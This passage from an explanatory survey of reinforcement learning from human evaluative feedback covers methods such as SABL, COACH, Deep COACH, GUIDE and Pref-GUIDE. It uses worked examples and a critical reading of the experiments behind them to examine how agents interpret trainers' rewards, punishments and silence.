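Agents that inferred the trainer's strategy needed about as many steps as agents that knew it, given that most of these averages have margins of 20 steps or more either way. With a balanced trainer, I-SABL needed 44 steps and SABL 47. I-SABL reduced effort most for the punishment-focused trainer, who had to give feedback 15 times, compared with 37 times for a SABL agent that ignored silence. As the agent improved, the trainer had less to punish, and I-SABL treated her silence as approval.

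Identifying one task out of 192 takes only 7.6 bits of information, but on most steps many of the tasks call for the same move, so even a correct response doesn't distinguish between them.

### Estimating a trainer's reliability

Advise requires a value for C in advance, and SABL requires one for ε. If the agent has other evidence about which actions are right, it can estimate a trainer's reliability from how often she agrees with that evidence. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) added this to Advise in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. Their agent estimates which actions are right from environment rewards and labels together, scores each trainer against that estimate, then repeats both steps.

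In a Pac-Man test with eight simulated trainers, whose reliabilities (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates of C approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than one with C fixed at 0.8 for every trainer. A trainer with C = 0.2 was as useful as one with C = 0.8, because the agent can reverse her labels once it has estimated that she is usually wrong.

Separate estimates also let the agent weigh one trainer against another. Suppose a trainer with C = 0.9 calls an action right and two trainers with C = 0.6 call it wrong. A majority vote would reject the action, but combining the odds gives 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4, so the action is four times as likely to be right as wrong.

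Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single estimate for each trainer with a range of plausible values, which is safer when labels are few. In Pac-Man, an agent that assumed C = 0.8 did badly when the true value was 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, while one that estimated C did well throughout. When the true value was 0.8, the agent that assumed it did best, by a small margin.

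Their agent also asks for labels on the steps it is least sure about. They tried it on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with four simulated trainers of reliability 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. For a virtual adult, blood glucose stayed in the target range 61% of the time without labels, 80% with labels on random steps and 89% with labels on uncertain steps. The order was the same for a virtual child and a virtual adolescent. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) deals with the same problem for comparisons, where several experts give preferences.

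No people took part in either experiment on estimating C, and both agents had an environment reward to check their trainers against. The virtual dog has no such reward. If it can only go east or north, then "east is right and C = 0.8" explains any record of labels as well as "north is right and C = 0.2". The designer has to choose between them by assuming that people are right more often than not.

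That seems a safe assumption for easy tasks. Loftin and colleagues measured average error rates of 8.5% among their volunteers and 3.4% in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. At 3.4%, a single press is enough for 95% confidence. But it is easy to see which side a rat is coming from, and trainers may be wrong far more often when good behaviour is harder to recognise. Cederborg and colleagues also note that a teacher who misjudges a move once is probably more likely to misjudge it again, which an average reliability does not capture.

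### When the trainer changes

SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer keeps the same strategy for the whole session. Loftin and colleagues checked this by comparing the first and second halves of each session. In the first volunteer study, the trainer's strategy stayed in the same category in 85% of sessions. The most common switch was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused. One trainer explained that they had allowed mistakes while the dog was new to the task and punished mistakes once it had learned.

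These categories are too coarse to show gradual changes, such as the shrinking praise in the garden experiments, and such changes can seriously mislead the agent. Suppose a trainer at first rewards almost every right action and ignores almost every wrong one, with the example's rates reversed (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9). After three rewards, the odds that an action is right are 729 to 1. If she then stops praising it because the dog has obviously learned it, each silence divides the odds by 4.6, and after five silences the agent's estimate is that the action is probably wrong. This is extinction again, even though the agent was never trying to collect rewards. I-SABL may partly correct for it by revising its estimate of her strategy, but it fits one strategy to the entire session.

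Loftin and colleagues suggest building a model in which the trainer's strategy can change, which could handle this. MacGlashan and colleagues question a more basic assumption of such models, that feedback depends on the behaviour the trainer wants and not on how the agent is currently behaving.

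## What if trainers judge improvement, not actions alone?

TAMER, Advise and SABL assume that an action deserves the same feedback whether the agent is a beginner or almost fully trained. Schoolteachers don't always mark like that. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) gives the example of a B, which is good news for a student who usually gets a C and bad news for one who usually gets an A+. Feedback is *policy-dependent* if it changes with the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give such feedback to a virtual dog.

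### One step, three histories

Trainers in earlier dog-training studies praised the dog less over time, which could have been a sign of policy dependence or of fatigue. So the researchers looked for a stronger effect, in which some trainers reward a step and others punish the same step, depending on what the dog did before.

Workers from Mechanical Turk had to teach a dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The grid had two rows of five squares. The dog started on the second square from the left in the bottom row, with two green squares between it and the yellow square at the right end. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green. A "good" dog took the shortest safe route, five steps by way of the top row. An "alright" dog also avoided the green but stepped left first, so it needed seven steps. The researchers told each worker which kind of dog they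 had and showed examples.

Each dog followed a script for three trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third every dog was "alright". After each step the worker set a slider like the one in the garden experiments, but with a scale from −50 to +50. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of the third trip, which was the same step to the left for everyone:

| Group | First two trips | Mean rating | Median rating |
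|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Steady | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving group differed significantly from both other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue might make people respond less, but it wouldn't make them reward a step that others punish. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and ratings varied widely within each group, so the experiment is better evidence that history matters than of the size of its effect.

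### A standard that rises with the agent

MacGlashan and colleagues propose modeling this kind of feedback with the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), because the standard of comparison, V(s), rises as the agent improves.

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions with rewards of 0, 6 and 10, and the choice affects nothing else. Its average reward is 5.3 if it picks at random, and 9.3 once it takes the best action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

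| Action pays | Advantage when choosing at random | Advantage when choosing the best 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | −9.3 |
| 6 | +0.7 | −3.3 |
| 10 | +4.7 | +0.7 |

The middle action first earns a small reward and later a punishment, although it pays 6 throughout. Praise for the best action fades as it becomes a habit, and reaches zero when the agent always chooses it. Behaviour analysts teach trainers to do much the same: to give larger rewards for larger improvements, to reduce rewards for established habits, and to reward a halfway step only until the learner can do better. (The last of these is also called "policy shaping", but it has nothing to do with Griffith and colleagues' method.)

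### From the policy gradient to COACH

If feedback is an estimate of the advantage, an agent can use it to change its policy directly, without learning a reward model. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for this is COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. (*Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) uses a different algorithm with the same name, which learns from corrections.)

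Let θ be the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and let ρ be the discounted reward the policy earns on average in the task the trainer has in mind. Nobody has to write that reward down. The *policy gradient theorem* gives the direction in which a small change to θ raises ρ fastest:

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to θ, and d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. Getting from here to COACH takes three steps:

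1. The probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0. Subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and turns each Q(s, a) into A(s, a).
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(s, a) turns the sum into an average over the actions the agent actually takes: ∇ρ ∝ E[A(s, a) ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)].
3. Each step the agent takes is then one sample of that average. The agent doesn't know A(s, a), so it uses the trainer's feedback f in its place:

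θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

In an ordinary *actor-critic* algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. In COACH, the trainer acts as the critic, making an action more likely by rewarding it and less likely by punishing it. Dividing by π(s, a) gives more weight to feedback on rare actions, which makes up for how seldom the agent tries them.

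If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might be better. The proof also covers feedback that is off by a fixed amount in each state, so a trainer who is equally over-generous about every action in a situation doesn't mislead the agent on average. But she has to know how the agent currently behaves, which she can only estimate by watching it.

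Most trainers can't give a reward of exactly 4.7 either. If ours instead gives +1 whenever the advantage is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, the actions worth 6 and 10 both earn +1 at first, and both become more common. When the worst action's probability falls below 25%, the agent's average rises above 6, and the trainer starts punishing the action worth 6. A trainer with a fixed standard of 5 would keep rewarding both actions equally, so its feedback wouldn't favor the better one.

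### Late feedback and silence

The real-time version of COACH applies each signal to the action d steps earlier, to allow for reaction time. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, e, which is a fading record of recent actions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

An action k steps further back gets λᵏ times as much credit. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds, on a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary signals of +1 and −1 they used λ = 0.95, which halves the credit about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer could also give +4, for which they used λ = 0.9999. The credit then takes almost four minutes to halve, so a +4 rewards nearly everything the robot has done recently.

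Spreading credit this way is safe if feedback equals the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fact that the advantages of an agent's later actions average zero, so they add noise but no bias to the credit for an earlier action. Signals of +1 and −1 needn't average zero, and in the example they average +0.8 once the agent chooses the best action 90% of the time. An earlier action can then gain credit just for leading to a place where praise is common. Wang, one of COACH's designers, reports that some enthusiastic trainers in a pilot study gave feedback too often for the algorithm, and notes that traces can make learning unstable when feedback gives only the sign of the advantage. This is one reason to offer trainers separate short and long traces.

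When the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and COACH leaves the policy unchanged, so a dog keeps its habits after the praise stops, as it does with TAMER. But COACH also learns nothing when a trainer stays silent to show disapproval.

### Simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard reward-maximizer, on a grid of 40 squares. The agent had to get from one corner to another without crossing the squares directly between them. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the researchers ran each combination 99 times:

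| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 on forbidden squares | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace, reasonably with λ = 0.9 |
| Fixed judgement: +1 for each right move as well | Failed, because of positive reward cycles | Did best | Did slightly worse than TAMER |
| Advantage under the agent's current policy | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Did very badly at first; 29% of runs never improved | Did best |

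COACH was the only one of the three that worked with every kind of feedback, though it needed a trace for the first kind. But the simulated trainer could calculate the exact advantage, which no person can. The paper's formula for TAMER also adds each signal to a running total, whereas real TAMER moves a prediction towards the signal. If the experiment followed that formula, its results are weaker evidence about TAMER than they appear to be.

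Wang also varied how often the simulated trainer gave advantage feedback. COACH performed about equally well whenever feedback came on at least 30% of steps, while TAMER failed to converge when it came on fewer than 60%.

Shah and colleagues found a flaw in COACH that these tests didn't expose. COACH doesn't discount later steps, so it acts as if γ = 1. In their example, going right gives a reward of 10 immediately, while going left gives 4 and then 10. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH learns to go left at any γ when trained on task rewards. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. They prove it converges for task rewards, fixed right-or-wrong feedback and advantages. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes the feedback never ends, so it doesn't cover the corridor, where praise stops once the agent reaches the goal.

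COACH is still slow compared with an agent that already knows the possible tasks. In another simulation, Wang tested COACH and TAMER against a program that chose from a list of tasks written in a formal logic. On four simple tasks, such as going to a table, the program with the list needed far fewer feedback signals. Its lead grew when 32.7% of the feedback was wrong, the error rate Wang's group had measured among Mechanical Turk workers. (That measurement depends on how the researchers translated each worker's task into logic.) The program with the list also learned five longer tasks in stages, such as patrolling between a table and a fridge, while COACH and TAMER learned none of them.

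### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could go forward, go backward, turn either way or stay still. The researchers designed its visual features by hand to pick out a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. One of them trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller to do five things:

- follow the ball;
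- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
- "hide", by backing away from the ball when it was near and turning away when it was far;
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

COACH learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked. For the back-and-forth task, the trainer taught the robot to approach and then turn away from each object separately, and the robot alternated between them when both were present. For the last task, the trainer used *lure training*, a method from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder and received a +4 on arrival. Afterwards it went to the cylinder without the ball.

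TAMER learned only the first three behaviours and tended to forget earlier lessons. The researchers found that praise could make it stop doing what it had been praised for. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view it correctly stayed still, but after one more reward it drove forward. If TAMER predicts 4 for staying and 3 for moving, a reward of +1 for staying is lower than predicted. With α = 0.5, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

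These training times are impressive for a robot that chose 30 actions a second. But the trainer had helped invent COACH and deliberately used the kinds of feedback it was designed for, so untrained people may not do as well.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot needed hand-made visual features. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaced them with a neural network that learned from raw images. Their Deep COACH made three main changes:

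- *A pre-trained encoder.* Deep COACH used the same kind of frozen encoder as Deep TAMER, taken from an *autoencoder* that had learned from 10,000 screenshots of an agent moving at random. The feedback trained only two small layers on top.
- *Feedback replay.* The agent stored each signal together with up to ten steps that led to it. On every step it sampled 16 of these stored windows and learned from them again. It weighted each old action by π_now/π_then, the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the agent took it.
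- *Entropy regularisation.* Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. Deep COACH added a strong push towards even probabilities, but always took the likeliest action. A small update could then visibly change its behaviour. If three actions have probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%, changing the favourite takes a shift about 25 times smaller (in log-odds) than at 90%, 5% and 5%.

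The researchers tested Deep COACH in a ten-by-ten room in the video game Minecraft, where the agent could move forward or turn left or right. One task was to find a gold block in the middle of the room, and the other was to keep walking clockwise round the edge. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER learned to find the block about as reliably, but on the walking task it often stopped and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did. Two of the researchers did all the training, with only five runs of the first task and three of the second for each algorithm, so the results demonstrate what Deep COACH can do but don't test it with ordinary users.

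Replay saves the trainer work, but it fits badly with COACH's premise that trainers judge improvement. The weighting corrects old feedback for changes in how often the agent chooses an action, but not for changes in what the trainer thinks of that action. Suppose the agent with three actions stored a reward for the middle one while it was still choosing at random. It now picks the best action 90% of the time, so the trainer would punish the middle one. The weighting reduces the old reward to 15% of its original strength (0.05/0.33), but it is still a reward. An old reward for the best action now counts 2.7 times as much as it did, even though the trainer would have stopped praising that action.

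Replay also lets the policy change while the trainer is silent, because the agent keeps learning from old signals. Late in the patrol task, Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to updates from replay. It usually recovered after a few more updates. They didn't test whether the cause was outdated feedback or the network overwriting what it had learned.

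### Do people's ratings behave like advantages?

People can't be using the advantage alone. If a dog always makes the same wrong turn, that turn is as good as its average behaviour, so the turn's advantage is zero. A trainer who gave only advantage feedback would never correct the dog. In the 2017 experiment, the steady group saw nearly this situation and gave an average rating of −18.3. They were presumably comparing what the dog did with what it should have done, as well as with what it usually did. Some may also have been annoyed, since they had already rated that step twice and the scripted dog had ignored them. But annoyance at being ignored can't explain the difference between the improving and degrading groups, because neither had rated the step before.

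People's ratings can also change while the agent's behavior stays the same. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) showed 90 Mechanical Turk workers 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. People who rated the clips "good" or "bad" gave the same answer both times for 76% of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, people repeated their exact score only 25% of the time, though 78% of their scores were within two points. Average ratings shifted noticeably for 74 of the 90 people, upwards for 48 and downwards for 26. Such drift may also explain Ji and Chen's results. It doesn't undermine the dog experiment, which compared groups at the same point in training, but it does make a single number a poor measure of an advantage. A step from 3 to 5 also may not mean as much to a person as a step from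 5 to 7.

Some people seem to judge actions more by a fixed standard. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that match according to certain rules. Two features of each attempt explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores, on average: how many of the three cards belonged to the solution, and how many of the rules the attempt satisfied. Nine people's scores depended significantly on only the first feature, seven people's on only the second, and the other 20 people's on both. This leaves little room for judging improvement, but people were unlikely to judge it anyway because the study told them the robot wouldn't learn during the session. The 84% is also higher than it would otherwise be because nearly everyone gave correct answers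 close to 10.

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) cites earlier tests of TAMER in which people gave more positive feedback as the robot improved. This is what we would expect if trainers judge actions by a fixed standard, since a better robot does more things right. If they instead judge an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the robot's current behavior, positive feedback should shrink as the robot improves. Feedback did fall as the agent learned in Deep COACH's experiments, but those trainers knew the theory.

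Even a trainer who wants to reward improvement may misjudge it. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users tend to assume their feedback has helped. A trainer who therefore overestimates her agent would hold it to too high a standard and punish real progress.

Recent work tends to build on policy dependence without testing it again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, treats the 2017 result as established. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) changes its rating categories during training to allow for people's shifting standards, based on psychological research from the early 2000s. The direct evidence is still mainly one experiment with a scripted dog, which showed that the agent's history can change a rating from punishment to reward. For now, the best argument for COACH may be that it can be used without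 settling the question, since in simulation it learned from fixed judgements almost as well as TAMER did.

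## How can an agent learn more from the same minutes of feedback?

How much an agent learns in a session depends on more than how it interprets each button press. The task may also supply a score that the agent can learn from. The trainer may be able to rate the agent continuously instead of pressing a button occasionally, and a learned model of her judgement can keep giving feedback after she leaves. If several people train the agent, it can combine their feedback.

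### Adding the task's own score

A trainer can judge a move immediately but makes mistakes, while an environment reward often comes late but is always correct because it defines success. This fits the Tetris results, in which TAMER learned fastest at the start but programs that learned from the game's score finished far ahead.

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to get both the fast start and the strong finish. They took two of the reward models, Ĥ, that people had taught to TAMER agents in Mountain Car. One came from a typical trainer and the other from the best of the 19. Each model then guided a Sarsa(λ) agent, which also received the environment reward of −1 per step. The trainers had already finished, so this cost them no extra time. The researchers tried eight ways of using the models:

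| How the agent used Ĥ | Total reward over 500 episodes, compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| *Action biasing*: add Ĥ to the action values, but only when choosing an action | Best of the eight |
| *Control sharing*: let the TAMER agent choose some of the actions | Second best |
| *Reward shaping*: add Ĥ to the environment reward | Better |
| *Q augmentation*: add Ĥ to the action values when choosing and when learning | Better |
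| Start with action values that match Ĥ | No consistent gain |
| Turn Ĥ into a potential for each state and reward increases in it | Little effect |
| Offer an extra action, "do what the TAMER agent would do" | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| Add Ĥ to the features that describe each action | Worse |

In the first three methods, the trainer's influence shrank by 2% after every episode, so it halved in about 34 episodes and fell to 13% after 100. The trainer guides the agent early on, and the environment reward determines what it finally learns. Almost all the methods that finished ahead of plain Sarsa(λ) stayed ahead even when the plain version ran for 1,000 episodes.

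The results in the table also depended on the agent's initial action values. Plain Sarsa(λ) did best when these values started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where the agent loses a point at every step. But with optimistic values, each action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so steering the agent towards the trainer's favourite action made that action look worse than the alternatives. Starting the values at about −120, roughly what a decent policy scores, removed this problem.

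Two trainers and one task are limited evidence, and Knox and Stone reported only the best of several settings for each method. They therefore retested the four successful methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), adding a second task in which a cart must balance a pole. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both TAMER and Sarsa(λ), and they worked over a wider range of settings than the other two retested methods. On the new task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best setting. Methods did better the more directly they affected the choice of action and the less they interfered with what the agent learned from the environment reward.

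In the corridor, adding the two rewards can keep the agent from ever finishing. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and Ĥ has learned the trainer's +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for the step back. At γ = 0.9, an agent at B can get a discounted total of 2 by finishing or about 2.1 by going back and forth forever, so it chooses the loop. Finishing becomes the better choice only when the weight on Ĥ falls below about 0.9.

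With action biasing, the agent learns from the environment reward alone that finishing is worth 1 and stepping back before finishing is worth 0.81. If the weight on Ĥ is β, the bias adds β to the value of finishing and subtracts 0.5β from the value of stepping back, so the agent finishes whatever the weight. If the trainer also rewards the backward step with +1, both values rise by β and the agent still finishes, because the environment reward makes finishing worth more.

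In these experiments the person taught first and the task's score came later. A trainer may also want to step in halfway, when she sees the agent going wrong. Knox and Stone let her do this by giving Ĥ more weight in the kinds of situation she has recently been teaching:

β = c (e · f) / Σf

Here f lists how active each feature of the current situation is, from 0 to 1, and e records how recently the trainer taught the agent while each feature was active. The maximum weight is c. Suppose one feature is fully active and was taught recently (e = 0.9), while another is half active and was taught longer ago (e = 0.3). The weight is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3)/(1 + 0.5), or 70% of the maximum. When the trainer stops teaching, the weight fades and the environment reward again guides the agent's behavior.

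One of the researchers trained agents this way, in sessions of about 8 minutes for the car and 15 for the pole. Both action biasing and control sharing outperformed Sarsa(λ) in every condition, and even the smallest improvement on the pole task almost doubled the reward. Teaching from the first episode helped more than teaching later, but practising alone first also helped. Over the same number of episodes after teaching began, agents that had already practised did better than those taught from the first episode in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. Because there were only three runs per condition and the trainer was an expert, the results show that these methods can help but give only a rough idea of how much.

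### Rating with a mouse

GUIDE, the system by Zhang and colleagues that outperformed Deep TAMER in two maze games, replaces the buttons with an on-screen panel. The trainer moves the mouse across the panel while watching the agent, and the mouse's position gives a rating between −1 and +1. GUIDE records a rating every half-second, or 1,200 in ten minutes.

The 1,200 ratings aren't all separate judgements, because a trainer who rests her hand while she thinks keeps sending her last rating, and GUIDE can't distinguish that from a deliberate one. A finer scale may not add much more information either, since Yu and colleagues found that people repeated their exact score out of ten only a quarter of the time. But the mouse lets a trainer distinguish a slightly bad move from a terrible one, and she doesn't have to decide each time whether a move deserves a press.

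Continuous ratings also make it simpler to account for the trainer's delay. Deep TAMER spreads each press over a window of recent actions, whereas GUIDE applies every rating to what the agent was doing a fixed time earlier. The researchers chose the delay by trying the system themselves, and set it to two seconds in Bowling and one second in the maze games. A fixed delay avoids penalizing several actions for one mistake. However, if a trainer takes half a second longer than the set delay, each of her ratings applies to the step after the one she meant.

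GUIDE then adds the rating to the environment reward and trains DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement-learning program, on the sum, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. This is reward shaping, which Knox and Stone found weaker than action biasing, and this discount factor has caused endless loops in other experiments. The design of the games probably prevented such loops here. In both mazes, the agent loses one point for every step and gains ten for reaching its target. A rating can't exceed +1, so it can at most cancel the step penalty, and no loop can earn a net reward. Every maze episode also ends within 15 seconds, and Bowling ends after ten rolls whatever the agent does. Adding the two rewards would be riskier in a task without these limits.

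While a person rates the agent's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict her ratings from what the agent sees and does. When she stops, the network supplies the ratings and the agent continues training. The network can apply her judgements to thousands of new situations, but it has only her ratings to learn from. It also copies her mistakes, and nobody is there to correct it when the agent reaches a situation she never rated.

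### Fifty untrained trainers

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithm or the games, a much larger group than in most earlier studies of this kind. They trained agents for three games:

- *Bowling*, in which the agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction.
- *Find Treasure*, in which the agent searches a maze and sees only the parts it has explored.
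- *Hide-and-Seek*, in which it has to catch another player who runs away.

Each person gave about ten minutes of feedback per game (five for Bowling, according to Ji and Chen, who later reused the data). The learned network then gave the feedback for another ten minutes. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's without human feedback, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the training time. In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better.

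Part of the benefit in the maze came from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, agents taught by the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests were uncovering Find Treasure's maze faster than DDPG agents. Later in training, both explored about equally fast. A person can reward an agent for entering an unexplored corridor, whereas an agent with only the environment reward gets no positive reward until it happens to find the treasure.

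The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can speed up learning on tasks with rare rewards, but it doesn't show which part of GUIDE caused the improvement. The Deep TAMER agents used buttons and a delay window, and they learned only from human feedback, while GUIDE also learned from the environment reward. The researchers showed examples of the learned network's predictions but did not measure how GUIDE performs without the network.

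Some people trained much better agents than others. Before the sessions, everyone took six short tests, including reacting to a colour change, predicting where a moving ball would go and recognising a rotated shape. People who ranked higher on the tests trained better agents (p = 0.001). The two tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes were the strongest predictors overall, and people with faster reflexes did better at Hide-and-Seek. The link with reflexes makes sense given the fixed delay, because a slow trainer's ratings would often apply to the wrong moment. The other links are harder to explain. People with good spatial skills may judge a maze search better, or some people may simply try harder at both the tests and the training.

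### Turning ratings into comparisons

GUIDE's stand-in learns to predict the trainer's ratings, so it can misjudge behaviours if her standards change. Suppose she first rates heading for the treasure 0.6 and dithering 0.2. Later she expects more and lowers every rating by 0.5, to 0.1 and −0.3. The agent also improves, so 90% of the dithering happens early and 90% of the heading for the treasure happens late. Both behaviours then average 0.15, and the stand-in learns to score them equally, although the trainer preferred heading for the treasure throughout.

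Pref-GUIDE, by Ji and Chen, avoids this by comparing ratings only with others given at about the same time. It changes only the stand-in and leaves the live session as it was. The method has three steps:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The trainer's standards are unlikely to change much in that time.
2. In each pair, the stretch of behaviour with the higher rating wins. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1), the pair counts as a tie.
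3. A reward model r learns to predict the winners with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for comparisons. The probability that stretch A beats stretch B is

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training minimizes −[y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)], where P is the predicted chance that A wins, and y is 1 if A won, 0 if B won and 0.5 for a tie. If the model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, it predicts a 73% chance that A wins. The penalty is 0.31 if A did win and 1.31 if B did, so reducing the penalty moves the scores towards the trainer's order.

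In the example, heading for the treasure is rated 0.4 higher than dithering both early and late, so the model learns the right order. The 45 pairs add no information to the ten ratings. The method helps by ignoring the part of each rating that depends on the trainer's current standard. But it never directly compares stretches more than five seconds apart, even when one is obviously better.

Ji and Chen tested this on the data from GUIDE's 50 trainers, without collecting new feedback. After the live session, the agents trained with the stand-in for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games when it used feedback from the 15 people who had done best on the cognitive tests, but with feedback from all 50 it fell slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparisons correct for shifts in a trainer's standards, but not for ratings given without paying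 attention.

The main evidence that people's standards drift is still Ji and Chen's plots, but ordinary inconsistency could also explain them. The plots also depend on how similarity was measured. Ji and Chen used a neural network to turn images of each stretch into a long list of numbers, then reduced the lists to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort distances. Two images of a maze can also look almost the same even when the agent is approaching the treasure in one and leaving it in the other.

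The researchers also took eight stretches per game from one trainer and compared each with its nearest neighbour at least 100 steps away in time. The behaviour looked nearly identical, but the ratings differed. They didn't compare these pairs with similar stretches rated seconds apart, which would have helped to separate drift from inconsistency.

In a test of the method's parts, the agents did worse when the researchers compared ratings across the whole session instead of within five-second windows. Drift would cause this, but short windows may help for other reasons, such as comparing behaviour in the same part of the maze. Removing the allowance for ties also hurt performance, which suggests that small differences between ratings are mostly noise.

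*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* also keeps the order of people's ratings and discards the numbers. Its method, R4, takes one stretch of behaviour from each rating category, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and trains the reward model to rank them correctly. With ratings from real people on two simulated robot tasks, R4 did better than an earlier method that fits each category to a fixed range of scores, although results varied a lot from person to person.

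### Choosing when to ask

While the trainer is present, the agent can save her time by asking for feedback only when it is likely to help. R4 follows a simple schedule, with frequent requests early in training and fewer later. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tests a rule called SPARQ, under which the agent asks for help if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each question it has to wait before asking again, and it can ask only a fixed number of questions in total.

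They tested the rule on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program in place of the human:

| When the arm asked | Final success rate | Share of the budget used | Questions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with always asking, but so did asking at random, so the experiment gives no sign that stalled progress was a better time to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest that the task was too easy for timing to matter, and that SPARQ spreads its questions more evenly. The program answered each question by supplying the right action, so the experiment tested corrections rather than good-or-bad feedback. An agent can also detect stalled progress only if it has a measure of progress,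 such as an environment reward or its distance from the cube.

Timing does seem to matter more in tasks that leave little room for error. Erskine and colleagues, whose agent asks about the steps it is least sure of, also tried it on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. They used one open map and three others with increasingly narrow routes. The score below measures how much reward the agent collected over the whole of training:

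| Map | Labels on random steps | Labels on uncertain steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open, with many routes | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Slightly constrained | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| More constrained | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Most constrained | 19.1 | 26.4 |

Without labels, the agent scored about zero on every map. Choosing which steps to label improved the score by 38% on the most constrained map and by 6% on the open one. A label at a gap that every route passes through helps far more than one elsewhere. But where many routes work, the agent can be unsure which of several good moves is best, and a label then makes little difference.

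The four trainers in this test were programs that always answered, whereas real people may ignore a question or answer it carelessly.

### Combining people who want the same thing

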